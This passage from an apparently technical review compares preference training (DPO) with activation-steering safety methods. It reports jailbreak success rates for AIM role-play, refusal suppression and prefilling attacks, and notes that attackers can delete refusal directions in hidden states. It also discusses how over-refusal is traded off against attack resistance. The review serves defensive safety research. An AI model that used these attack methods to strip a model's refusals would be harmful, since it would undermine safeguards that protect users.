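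That is a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions, in one small model. Labunets also tested only the deletion of a single direction, and an attacker can delete several if one isn't enough. The paper says that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. Still, the result fits the DeepAlign experiment in which replacing varied safe answers with stock refusals made the model much easier to attack through its hidden states. Varying the openings takes almost no extra effort, so developers could add it to any of the internal methods, and tests of those methods should include it in the output-trained baseline.

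### Preference training against steering

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared one output method with three internal ones on the same data. The output method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The internal methods steer the model's hidden states at one layer. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference between the average states for safe and unsafe answers, probe steering adds a linear probe's direction, and flow steering uses a small network trained to move unsafe states towards safe ones.

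All four methods used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers and were tested on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless instructions and repeated the tests without renewing the safeguards. The table gives averages over the three models before and after this fine-tuning. AIM is a role-play jailbreak, and refusal suppression tells the model not to use the usual refusal phrases.

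| Method | AIM, before | AIM, after | Suppression, before | Suppression, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| CAA | 40.7% | 73.9% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 21.7% | 16.4% |
| Probe steering | 40.9% | 73.5% | 28.9% | 39.1% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| Flow steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 28.1% | 30.8% |

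DPO was by far the safest method before the fine-tuning. Flow steering, the best of the internal methods, over-refused about as often but let through more than ten times as many attacks. The fine-tuning weakened DPO the most, raising AIM's success rate against it by about 41 percentage points, but DPO was still the safest of the four.

On the smallest model, flow steering sometimes matched or beat DPO when both had only a small set of carefully filtered pairs, but DPO kept improving as the set grew. The choice of layer also made a large difference. On Llama, flow steering at layer 8 cut the AIM jailbreak's success rate to 7.7%, but harmless fine-tuning raised it to 71.2%. At layer 16, the rate was 15.3% before fine-tuning and 9.9% after.

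These results aren't direct evidence against circuit breakers or label losses. Steering shifts a trained model's hidden states at one layer, while those methods retrain the weights, which lets the layers adapt to one another. The attacks also weren't adaptive, so DPO's 2.7% may be too optimistic.

Guan and colleagues found a more promising way to combine hidden states with DPO. They had a probe check the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model's answers and substituted a refusal for any it flagged. The average success rate of the two jailbreaks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe read the hidden states of a separate 32-billion-parameter model as that model processed the finished answers, so this version works like an outside filter and takes more computation than a probe on the original model's own states.

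### Fair comparisons

Guan and colleagues' comparison of DPO with flow steering is one of the fairer comparisons because both methods used the same data and had nearly the same over-refusal before the fine-tuning, though they used different amounts of computation. Most of the experiments with trained hidden layers are harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training with and without internal disturbance, but adding the disturbance took about nine times as much computation. A fairer baseline would use the same amount of computation for output training, perhaps on more varied jailbreaks or longer harmful openings.

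The baseline should also be trained on the best available examples. Prefilling almost always succeeded against Li and Kim's output-trained version of Llama 2. Qi and colleagues used 256 recovery examples and no internal loss to train a chat version of the same model, which cut prefilling's success rate to 4.5%. The tests differ, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable, but the large gap in Li and Kim's experiment probably overstates what their method would add to good output training.

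If the internal loss uses harm labels, the output-trained model should receive the same labels, for example as a written judgement before its answer. Otherwise a researcher could attribute an improvement to supervising hidden layers when it came from the labels.

Over-refusal needs the most care because developers can lower a model's attack success rate by making it refuse more. Suppose a model trained with an internal loss has a 5% attack success rate and 30% over-refusal, while a model trained only on outputs has 12% and 10%. Neither is clearly better. Researchers should train the output-only model on more refusals until it also over-refuses 30% of the time, then attack both models again with methods adapted to each. If the output-only model's attack success rate has also fallen to 5%, the internal loss has shown no advantage over training on more refusals.
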